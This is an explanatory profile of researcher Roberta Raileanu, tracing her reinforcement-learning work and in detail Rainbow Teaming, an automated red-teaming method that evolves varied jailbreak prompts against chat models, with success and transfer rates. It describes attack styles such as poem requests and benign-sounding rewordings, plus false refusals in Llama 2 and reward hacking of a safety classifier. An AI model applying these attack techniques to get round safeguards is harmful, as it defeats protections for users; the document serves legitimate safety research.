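# Roberta Raileanu: automated red-teaming, robustness and open-ended AI research

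## Who is Roberta Raileanu, and what does a reader need to know first?

Roberta Raileanu is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, where she leads the Open-Endedness team, and an adjunct professor at University College London (UCL). She began in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and later moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her main link to AI safety is Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that uses evolutionary search to find many different prompts that make a language model misbehave. It is a form of automated red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do, and in automated red-teaming, software writes the attacks.

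### From astrophysics to DeepMind

Raileanu came to computer science from physics. She won medals at international physics and astrophysics olympiads as a school student, then studied astrophysical sciences at Princeton from 2012 to 2016, where she simulated supernovae and wrote a thesis on estimating redshifts for a sky survey. She did her doctorate at New York University under Rob Fergus from September 2016 to September 2021. In her curriculum vitae, she lists four internships from those years: Facebook AI Research in New York (2017), Microsoft Research in Cambridge (2018), Facebook AI Research in London (2019), and DeepMind (the first half of 2021). Most of that work concerned agents that have to act in unfamiliar situations.

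She joined Meta as a research scientist in October 2021 and left in May 2025 for Google DeepMind, where she has led the Open-Endedness team since October 2025. Tim Rocktäschel, who supervised her 2019 internship, previously led the team, according to his London Tech Week speaker page. Since September 2023 she has also held a post at UCL, where she advises doctoral students and co-teaches a course on open-endedness that she helped develop.

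Some outdated profiles, including an old copy of her own home page, still place her at Meta. She held the DeepMind post in June 2026, when she gave the London talk that Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports. In a profile published before the event, Air Street Press wrote that she was building a new group at DeepMind, Open-Ended Discovery, which aims to build software that finds new knowledge, capabilities or algorithms in a self-improving loop.

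Three projects stand out from her Meta years. Raileanu describes the first two on that old home page:

- She started and led the tool-use team for Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, which enabled the model to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and other software.
- She led the AI Scientist team, which worked on agents that propose hypotheses, write code, run experiments and start again from the results.
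- She was the last-listed author of Rainbow Teaming.

Rainbow Teaming is the work of twelve people from Meta, UCL and the University of Oxford, including Raileanu (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024, *Rainbow Teaming*). The paper lists Mikayel Samvelyan, Sharath Chandra Raparthy and Andrei Lupu as equal contributors and as the contacts for correspondence, but its first page does not show who had which idea. It cites an earlier work led by Samvelyan as a direct inspiration. Raileanu is listed last, and the order is the same for the version at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in dblp's *Roberta Raileanu*, her entry in a computer-science bibliography. In this field the last place usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. That fits her curriculum vitae, which lists Samvelyan, then a doctoral student, among the people she mentored at Meta.

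### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and this training doesn't stop it from continuing a scam letter. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the predecessor of Llama 3, describes this second stage in unusual detail. The paper is relevant here because Llama 2's chat version became one of Rainbow Teaming's main targets.

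Meta began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired responses. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw an unsafe answer, then wrote a safe and helpful answer to each. After only a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators wrote a hostile prompt, read several of the model's replies and picked the safest. Meta used those choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as the annotators would, and then adjusted the chat model until its replies scored well.

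In a further step called context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the more careful replies that resulted, and trained the model to give those replies without the sentence. This sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new reply only where the reward model preferred it to the old one.

One example in the paper shows the effect. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the model wrote a complete letter from a traveller who had supposedly lost everything in a robbery. The later version declined and explained why.

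Refusal training also causes false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. Meta measured a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on its ordinary test prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that its researchers had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Words like "bomb" were sometimes enough to cause a false refusal. This suggests that the model may be responding to how a request looks, a weakness that attackers use.

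### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes to make a language model give an unsafe or wrong answer. It can look ordinary. Meta's guidelines for annotators classified such prompts by risk category, meaning the topic (theft, self-harm, bad medical advice), and by attack vector, meaning the style of asking (a false premise, an appeal to authority, deliberate misspelling, role play, a language other than English). Rainbow Teaming later arranged its prompts along almost the same two dimensions.

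An example from OpenAI shows why rewording works. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a model with refusal training, two questions about setting off pyrotechnic charges that called for the same technical information. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspect. Its training had focused on judging the user's intent from the prompt, so a change of tone changed its response even though the information was equally dangerous.

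OpenAI's remedy, which it used in GPT-5, moves the judgement from the question to the answer. Two scores between 0 and 1, one for the safety of a reply (*s*) and one for its helpfulness (*h*), determine the reward during training:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward in training, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it helps nobody. The model therefore does best on a doubtful request by giving general information or a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The new version was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own models, but the shift extends beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing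 line of research that also tries to get beyond bare refusals. Rainbow Teaming's 2024 success rates were measured on Llama models that predate this change.

### Red-teaming by hand

The US military used red teams in Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Until recently, red-teaming a language model meant paying people to attack a chatbot with hostile prompts.

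Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker held a short conversation with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure, and it produced the kind of comparison used to train a reward model. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Models trained with RLHF became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while size made no clear difference for plain language models.

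Meta did the same for Llama 2 with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found problems that a fixed test seldom reveals. For instance, asking early versions for a song or a poem reliably got them to produce material they would otherwise withhold. Meta used the findings in further training, and the number of successful attacks one person could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended on inputs or in situations unlike its training. The drop counts as a gain in robustness, but only against the attacks these people thought of. *HarmBench* (2024), an independent, standard set of tests for automated attacks, also ranks the Llama 2 chat models as the most robust against many of the attacks it covers.

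Money is an obvious limit of this approach, but for Rainbow Teaming the more important limit is that a small group can write most of the attacks. About 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks in the Anthropic collection came from roughly 50 of the workers, so the data set largely reflects their habits. Nobody can tell from it which attacks they never thought of.

### Handing the attack to software

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, most of them at DeepMind, proposed to let one language model attack another. Their procedure has three stages:

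1. An attacking model writes test questions.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, flags the harmful answers.

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their main experiment looked for offensive language, and they tried four ways of generating the questions. The simplest was to give the attacker the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue. Of the half a million questions it generated, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They also tried putting some of the successful questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, or fine-tuning the attacker on them. Both variants drew offensive replies more often.

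The most aggressive variant used reinforcement learning. Write *x* for a question, *y* for the chatbot's reply and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the classifier's estimate of how harmful the reply is. Training changes the attacker so as to raise the average value of *r*. Left alone, such an attacker tends to find one question that works and repeat it for ever, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting behaviour:

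total loss = α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

Lowering α lets the attacker succeed more often but makes its questions less varied. With α at 0.3, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, over ten times the simplest method's rate of 3.7%. But it repeatedly exploited one weakness: 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A developer who saw only the 40% figure would think the chatbot far worse than the 3.7% suggests, and would learn much less about where it fails than from the simplest method's results.

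Perez and colleagues did not regard this trade-off as fatal. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a set overlap, so a lower score means more variety. They also thought it useful to have several methods, some for broad coverage and others for imitating a determined attacker. Still, among the simplest method, the example-based method, reinforcement learning and the human writers, none beat any other on both success and variety.

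Samvelyan and colleagues call the trade-off "steep" and designed Rainbow Teaming to remove it. Their method builds variety into the search by keeping the best prompt found so far for each pairing of a risk category with an attack style. They also criticise newer automated methods such as PAIR and TAP for needing a person to spell out each harmful behaviour in advance, which makes human effort grow in step with the number of prompts. They want variety because a tester who misses a whole kind of attack leaves it for someone else to find, and because a model trained on one kind of attack is unlikely to resist the rest.

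### Open-endedness

The idea behind the method came from a small field outside security that studies open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and learnable things instead of converging on one goal. Biological evolution is the usual example. Rocktäschel (2025), in *Open-Endedness and World Models*, credits Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune with pioneering open-endedness in AI.

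Stanley's formative experience was on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. According to Lila's *What's a science startup doing with an open-endedness team*, he picked an image that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had turned into a racing car. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to keep the face. Stanley and Lehman generalized from this in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, and Raileanu showed their claim on screen in her 2026 talk: "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." According to Air Street Press, her own example was the computer. Nobody in the 1800s could have arrived at one by building a bigger abacus, because it needed the vacuum tube, which was developed by people who wanted to amplify radio signals.

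A single counterexample would disprove this as a universal statement. The argument about search requires only the weaker claim that the steps to an invention are *rarely* made with that invention in mind. If so, a search that keeps only the solutions that look closest to the goal will often discard ones needed to reach it. Researchers in the field call such a solution a stepping stone, meaning one worth keeping because it may lead to a better solution to a different problem.

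Stanley and his collaborators built algorithms on this principle, first to find variety alone and then to find a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The second approach is called quality-diversity search, and Rainbow Teaming applies it to attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues reason that a prompt that gets a model to help plan a crime may, after small changes, get it to help with hacking, so a success in one category can be a stepping stone to another. Their method is open-ended only in a limited sense, because people choose the categories beforehand. The main safety experiments use ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack, so the search can keep improving prompts for those hundred combinations but cannot add new categories.

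## What did her reinforcement-learning work find about coping with unfamiliar situations?

In her reinforcement-learning work, Raileanu studied why agents that play a game well in training do badly in slightly different environments. These agents learned from scratch in simulated worlds, and the benchmark records they set between 2020 and 2023 are now of historical interest. Some of the ideas lasted longer because they were later used in Rainbow Teaming.

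### Why agents fail on new levels

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. Many methods also train a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

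An agent tested in the same world it trained in can do well by memorising a route. To test for more general learning, researchers use procedurally generated games, in which a program builds a new layout for each level but keeps the rules and aim the same. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on 200 levels of one such game, Maze. It scored 9.1 on those levels and 5.5 on new ones. In Heist, another game in the same set, its score fell from 7.1 to 2.5.

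### RIDE: a reward for changing something

Some games make learning harder still because they give a reward only at the end. An agent that has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball may act at random for millions of steps without getting a reward. The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus for exploring. One common bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, but in a generated world almost every state is new, so the bonus doesn't guide its exploration. Another rewards the agent when it fails to predict what happens next, and this bonus fades as its predictions improve.

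Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, rewarded the agent for actions that change its own representation of its surroundings. The representation, φ(*s*), is a list of numbers that a network computes from the state *s*. Two helper networks shape it during training. One predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and the other looks at the representations before and after and works out which action came between them. Neither task gives the network a reason to record things that the agent cannot influence. When an action takes the agent from *s* to *s′*, the bonus is

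bonus = ‖φ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)‖ / √*N*(*s′*)

The numerator is the distance between the two representations. *N*(*s′*) counts how often the agent has been in the new state during the current episode (one attempt at a level). The agent therefore earns a reward of 2 for a change of size 2 on its first visit to a state, and 1 on its fourth. Without this divisor, the agent learned to go back and forth between two states with very different representations.

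The main tests compared RIDE with four other methods in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys, boxes and locked doors. The other methods were IMPALA, a standard algorithm with no bonus, Count and RND, which add a bonus for novelty, and ICM, which adds one for prediction errors. In one experiment, Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the game's reward and let the agents explore a chain of ten rooms. When the maze never changed, RIDE reached the tenth room, Count and RND the ninth, and ICM the sixth. When the maze changed with every episode, RIDE still explored all ten rooms, while Count reached only the fourth, RND the third and ICM the second. With the game's reward restored, only RIDE solved the hardest tasks. The other methods received no reward on them even after more than 100 million frames.

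The bonuses help explain the difference. In a seven-room maze, RIDE's average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for stepping forward and 0.007 for turning. ICM's was between 0.0052 and 0.0056 for all three, so it hardly distinguished useful actions from idle ones.

RIDE outperformed other methods mostly in environments that change. On the first level of a Mario game, even IMPALA learned about as well as the rest, and in VizDoom, a fixed three-dimensional maze, RIDE only matched ICM. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also saw a possible danger in the method, since large changes can be bad. They tested it in a grid with moving obstacles, where chasing an obstacle would earn a large bonus but hitting one carried a one-point penalty. The agent learned to avoid collisions, but only in a game that already penalized them. They left it to future research to find algorithms that can distinguish desirable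 from undesirable impact and so constrain an agent to act safely.

### AMIGo: a teacher that sets goals

RIDE's bonus follows a fixed formula. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, a paper that Raileanu co-wrote, trained a second network to set goals instead. This "teacher" picks a tile in the grid, and the "student" has to change what is on it, whether by moving there, picking up a key or opening a door. The student earns more for reaching the goal quickly. The teacher's reward depends on how many steps the student needed:

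- +0.7 if the student reached the goal in *t\** steps or more
- −0.3 if it needed fewer steps, or never got there

The threshold *t\** rises by one whenever the student has met it ten times in a row. The teacher loses reward when its goals are trivial or impossible, so training pushes it towards goals that are hard but within reach. In one run, the teacher began with nearby tiles, moved on to tiles behind doors, and ended with goals that required the student to clear obstacles. Both networks also earn a reward when the student solves the actual task, which discourages the teacher from leading the student away from the solution.

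Campero and colleagues compared AMIGo with six other methods on six MiniGrid tasks, with five training runs each. On the three medium-difficulty tasks, AMIGo scored 0.93, 0.92 and 0.83 out of 1, about the same as RIDE and RND. On the easiest of the three hard tasks, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.23 for RND and 0.19 for RIDE. On the other two hard tasks, AMIGo averaged 0.44 and 0.17, while every other method scored zero.

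AMIGo could solve the hardest task, but probably did so in only one run out of five. Its mean score of 0.17 and reported spread of 0.34 are exactly what five runs would give if one scored 0.85 and the others scored zero. This version also required both networks to see the whole grid, because the goals were coordinates.

### One network for two jobs

RIDE and AMIGo help an agent find rewards in worlds that keep changing. The 2021 paper on value and policy examined what an agent memorises once it has found them. Standard agents often use a single network both to choose actions and to estimate value, and Raileanu and Fergus argued that estimating value makes the network worse at choosing actions.

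Their example comes from Ninja, a game in which the exit is always somewhere to the right and is worth 10 points. Two levels begin with effectively the same scene, and the best first move in both is to go right. A trained agent needs 24 steps to reach the exit in one level and 50 in the other. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 0.1%, as in their experiments, the opening scene is worth about 9.76 points in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. To predict both values correctly, a network has to tell the levels apart, and it can do so only by their decoration, such as a black background in one and a blue background in the other. If the same network also chooses the actions, its choices can come to depend on the background, and then a new level with a new background misleads the agent.

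Using two networks had not worked in earlier research, because the signal for improving a policy is too sparse and noisy to teach a network much about images. In a method called DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus also trained the policy network to predict an action's advantage instead of value. Advantage is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do in that position, and it depends less than value on how far away the exit is. A second version, IDAAC, adds another network that predicts which of two moments in an episode came first, and trains the policy network to make that prediction impossible. This removes clues about how much of the level remains.

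They tested both on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark built to measure this kind of failure, with 200 training levels per game and ten runs per method. The table gives average scores across the games, scaled so that PPO is 100 in each column. The two numbers in a row therefore cannot be compared with each other.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC (Raileanu's earlier method) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
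| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The two new methods, DAAC and IDAAC, outscored all the others on new levels. PPG scored higher on the training levels, although Raileanu and Fergus write that their methods beat every rival there too. IDAAC led DAAC by 1.4 points, with a spread of about 6 points between runs, so the experiment detected little benefit from IDAAC's extra network.

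The average also combines very uneven results. In BigFish, IDAAC raised the score on new levels from PPO's 3.7 to 18.5. In Maze, it scored 5.6 against PPO's 5.5. The gap between training and new levels shrank in Maze, but only because IDAAC scored lower in training, with 6.4 against PPO's 9.1.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels played new ones better but predicted value less accurately. This fits their explanation, although value is harder to predict across 10,000 levels in any case. In a more direct test, they kept the advantage task but put value prediction back into the same network, and performance on new levels dropped. They acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

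### Open-ended play at DeepMind

All of these experiments changed the layout of a game but kept its aim, while a much larger DeepMind project changed both. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built XLand, a three-dimensional world in which each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. The goals consist of simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or holding a yellow one. In hide and seek, each player's goal is a single relation: the seeker must see the hider, and the hider must stay out of the seeker's sight.

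Training on a fixed mix of tasks was not enough, so the system kept changing the tasks it generated as a population of agents improved. Each new generation of agents began by learning from the previous one. The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, and it could play Capture the Flag, which had never appeared in its training.

"Some reward" is a modest standard, because a player earns it for any moment its goal is satisfied, whether or not it plays well overall. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any specific task. For example, the agent tried things until something worked. They also found that about half an hour of further training could greatly improve the agent on a new task, on which an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

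Raileanu, who was an intern there that year, is one of 17 authors. They are listed alphabetically by first name, so her position doesn't reflect her share of the work.

### Regret, and how MAESTRO uses it

XLand selected its training tasks with hand-written rules. A more general method is to choose them by regret, the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done. If the best possible player would earn 10 points on a level and the agent earns 7, its regret is 3. If no player can earn points on a level, the regret is 0. Searching for high regret therefore finds levels that the agent fails but could learn to handle, and avoids the impossible levels that would fill a search for low scores.

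Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, with Raileanu among the authors, applied this to games for two opposing players, where the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. An open field is hard against someone who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hard against someone who defends. They illustrate the problem with invented regrets for three opponents and four levels:

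| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A trainer who picks the level with the highest average regret and then the opponent with the highest average regret gets level 3 and opponent C, where the regret is 0.4. This method misses the agent's worst weakness, which is against opponent A on level 1, where the regret is 0.6.

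MAESTRO looks for such pairs directly. Its opponents are frozen earlier copies of the agent in training, and each has its own store of levels on which the agent did badly against it. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose an opponent, usually the one whose store contains the level with the highest regret.
2. Half the time, train the agent against that opponent on one of the stored levels.
3. Otherwise, generate a random level, estimate the agent's regret on it and store the level if the regret is high enough.
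4. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the agent to the opponents.

Nobody knows the best possible score on a random level, so the method has to estimate regret. In one of the two test games, it did this by subtracting the score the agent expected from the best score so far on that level.

That game was LaserTag, in which two agents with a narrow field of view try to tag each other among walls. The other game was a car race that the agents see as images. The six rival methods combined two ways of choosing levels (at random or by regret) with three ways of choosing opponents: the current agent, all its past copies equally, or mainly the past copies that beat it most often. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that when there is only one level, MAESTRO becomes a variant of the third way of choosing opponents, with regret in place of the chance of winning.

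Agents trained with each method then played a tournament on human-designed levels that no agent had seen, including 13 for LaserTag and a set of Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO had the best overall results in both games. On a smaller selection of levels, it also beat specialists trained only on the level being tested, for the same number of updates. When Samvelyan and colleagues kept the stored levels but chose opponents at random or by win rate, the agents learned more slowly and were less robust, which supports the claim that level and opponent should be chosen together.

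They also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's policy makes its worst-case regret as small as possible. They did not prove that training reaches one, and they list the conditions under which it does as an open question.

### MADRID: a map of one agent's mistakes

MAESTRO uses regret to train an agent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), which Raileanu did not co-write, uses regret to find faults in an agent that has already been trained. The researchers applied their method, MADRID, to TiZero, which had trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster and was then the strongest agent for a simulated eleven-a-side football game.

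A level is a starting position for the ball and 20 players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It keeps a separate copy of this map for each of 51 comparison agents, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. Each of the resulting 8,160 cells stores the position with the highest estimated regret for TiZero found so far. The search is a form of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid. It takes a stored position, shifts the ball and the players slightly at random, and estimates TiZero's regret in the new position. It then stores the new position in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret.

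To estimate regret at a position, MADRID has the comparison player play from it against TiZero, then has TiZero play from it against itself. A goal counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0, averaged over four attempts. The estimated regret is the difference between the two averages. If the comparison player scores in three of its four attempts and TiZero in one, with no goals conceded, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the estimated regret is 0.5. The comparison player may be much weaker over a whole match, but doing better from this one position is enough to show that a better course of action existed.

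The search found that TiZero was ineffective in some positions close to the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. From each cell, a developer can also see where on the pitch the problem lies and which player copes better there. But the method misses any mistake that all 51 comparison players also make, and 48 of those players are earlier versions of TiZero.

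### What carried over to language models

The Rainbow Teaming paper names the earlier MADRID work as its direct inspiration, and the two methods share a basic procedure. Both keep a grid of the worst failures found so far, alter one slightly, and store the result if it makes the target fail more badly. Rainbow Teaming replaces MADRID's positions on a pitch with kinds of risk and styles of attack, and uses a language model to rewrite the prompt instead of adding random noise.

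Rainbow Teaming does not use regret in the same form as MADRID. MADRID used a football simulator that records goals, so anyone can check that TiZero lost from a position where another player won. A conversation has no such score, so Rainbow Teaming relies on a language model to judge which of two replies is more harmful. Its results are therefore only as reliable as that model's judgement.

In Raileanu's game experiments, agents repeatedly coped better with new situations after training on varied ones, and only tests on levels kept out of training could show whether they did. These lessons about training and testing loosely connect the experiments to Rainbow Teaming, which doesn't use RIDE's bonus or the separate networks for value and policy. For a language model, the equivalent of a new level is a kind of attack that its safety training did not include.

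## How well did Rainbow Teaming work, and what do its success rates measure?

Each run of Rainbow Teaming ends with an archive of 100 prompts, one for each pairing of ten risk categories with ten attack styles. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those prompts that draw a response an evaluator labels unsafe. Samvelyan and colleagues used two language models as evaluators. GPT-4 judged whether a response was unsafe in general. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted a success only if the response was unsafe under the prompt's assigned risk category.

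### Results on the 2024 models

In the main experiment, Rainbow Teaming attacked four chat models, with three runs of 2,000 rounds per model. In each round, a language model rewrote stored prompts, and a new prompt replaced the one in its cell if a second language model judged that it drew a more harmful response. GPT-4 classified about 92% of the final prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. (7B means 7 billion parameters.) The success rate was also at least 90% against the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat, so the larger models did no better. Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, so the figures are now of historical interest.

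*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, reports that the method also helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3. The Llama 3 model in this experiment may already have benefited from that work, but it was no more resistant than Llama 2 by this measure.

The four models ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can put before every conversation. Samvelyan and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-chat 7B under each of two system prompts. One told the model only to be helpful. The other, Llama 2's original prompt, also told it to avoid harmful, illegal and biased content. Meta had withdrawn the original prompt because it caused too many false refusals.

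| System prompt | ASR by GPT-4 | ASR by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpful | 82% | 93% |
| Helpful and safe | 51% | 74% |

A few sentences of safety instructions cut the attack success rate by 41 percentage points when measured with GPT-4, but by only 21 when measured with Llama Guard. The two evaluators' results are close when almost every attack works, but differ much more on how far a defence helps, which is what a developer would want to know.

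### What each part of the search adds

Four comparisons, all on Llama 2-chat 7B, changed one part of the method at a time.

One version wrote every new prompt from scratch instead of rewriting a stored one, which tests whether stored prompts are useful starting points for new ones. A second version rewrote stored prompts but always kept them in the same cell, so a prompt about fraud could only lead to another prompt about fraud in the same style. The full method outperformed both, so reusing stored prompts and moving them between categories both help.

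A third version removed the similarity filter, which discards a rewritten prompt if its wording overlaps too much with the prompt it came from. The filter had discarded about 24% of rewritten prompts. Without it, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much less varied, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The search put nearly the same prompt into many cells, so a file-compression program shrank the unfiltered set to less than a sixth of its size, compared with about a third for the filtered set.

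Ranking the two versions by ASR alone would favor the worse one. The result also qualifies the claim that Rainbow Teaming removes the trade-off between success and variety. Some trade-off remains, although the more varied version's ASR was only seven points lower here.

The last comparison tested the Judge, the model that compares the attacked model's responses to a new prompt and the stored one to decide which prompt to keep. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced it with a rule that kept whichever prompt got the higher "unsafe" probability from Llama Guard. The resulting archives had a higher ASR when scored with Llama Guard but a lower one when scored with GPT-4, and the researchers found the prompts worse when they read them. The search had optimized for Llama Guard's scores in particular, a failure known as reward hacking. It also stalled, because a prompt with a probability close to 1 leaves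 almost no room for a higher score, while the Judge's comparisons have no such limit. This experiment started from a different set of prompts, so its rates are not comparable with the 92% in the main experiment.

### Do the prompts work on other models?

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the prompts exploited quirks of one model or weaknesses that many models share. They tried the archives built against each of the four models on the other three and on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. They gave each prompt four tries and counted a success if Llama Guard flagged any of the four responses.

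| Archive built against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive's ASR on another model was half its ASR on the original one, but the rate depended strongly on the direction of transfer. Prompts developed against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while those developed against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Breaking a more resistant model takes a better attack, which usually works on weaker models too. A developer who tests only on a weak model will therefore collect attacks that reveal little about a strong one.

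Prompts written for Vicuna worked in 93% of tries on Mistral but only 3% on Llama 2, even though Vicuna is a modified version of Llama 2.

Based on the 66% on GPT-4o, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that there was no significant difference between open and closed models. One closed model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the rate varied from 12% to 66% depending on where the prompts came from. The test does show that someone with no access to a model's internals can prepare attacks on a freely available model and expect many of them to work on other models.

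### Trivia and cybersecurity

Rainbow Teaming can also search for failures other than unsafe replies. One experiment searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong, sorted by topic, question word and length. The larger Llama 2-chat 70B also answered each question, and a judge model compared the two answers. A question scored 1 if it was factual and the larger model's answer was better. Any other question scored 0.1 and stayed in the archive only if its cell was otherwise empty, in case it led to a better one. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The smaller model answered "USS Enterprise" and the larger one answered "Pequod".

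Rainbow Teaming's average score was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for a version that wrote each question from scratch. A stored question can score only 1 or 0.1, so about 90% of Rainbow Teaming's questions succeeded, compared with a little over three-quarters of the other version's. Rainbow Teaming also filled more of the grid (97% against 90%) and produced more varied questions. These results are further evidence that stepping stones help, this time from a task unrelated to safety.

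The trivia search has the same limitation as MADRID, since it cannot find a question that both models get wrong. It also relies on a judge model instead of an answer key to evaluate the answers.

The cybersecurity experiment searched for prompts that get a model to write insecure code or help with an attack. An automated classifier labelled every final prompt a success against all four target models, an attack success rate of 1.00. Human experts checked one run and put the rate between 0.80 and 0.94, depending on the target. The search had used the same classification procedure to decide which prompts to keep, so a thorough search would score close to 1.00 even if some responses were harmless. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that the field needed a better evaluation.

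### Why 92% on one test and under 1% on another?

In the main experiment, the search could cover any subject within each broad category. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks on language models, instead specifies 100 harmful behaviours that an attacker has to elicit. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, ten per behaviour, and again gave each prompt four tries. They compared the results with those of PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly refines a prompt aimed at one specified behaviour.

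| Method | Successes by the benchmark's classifier | Successes by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, 1,000 prompts | 8, covering 7 behaviours | 66, covering 41 behaviours |
| PAIR with the same attacking model, 2,000 prompts | 1, covering 1 behaviour | 14, covering 11 behaviours |
| PAIR as first published | 4 behaviours | not given |

Rainbow Teaming outperformed PAIR with half as many prompts. But only 0.8% of its prompts in this comparison succeeded by one count and 6.6% by the other, compared with a reported rate of more than 90% in the main experiment.

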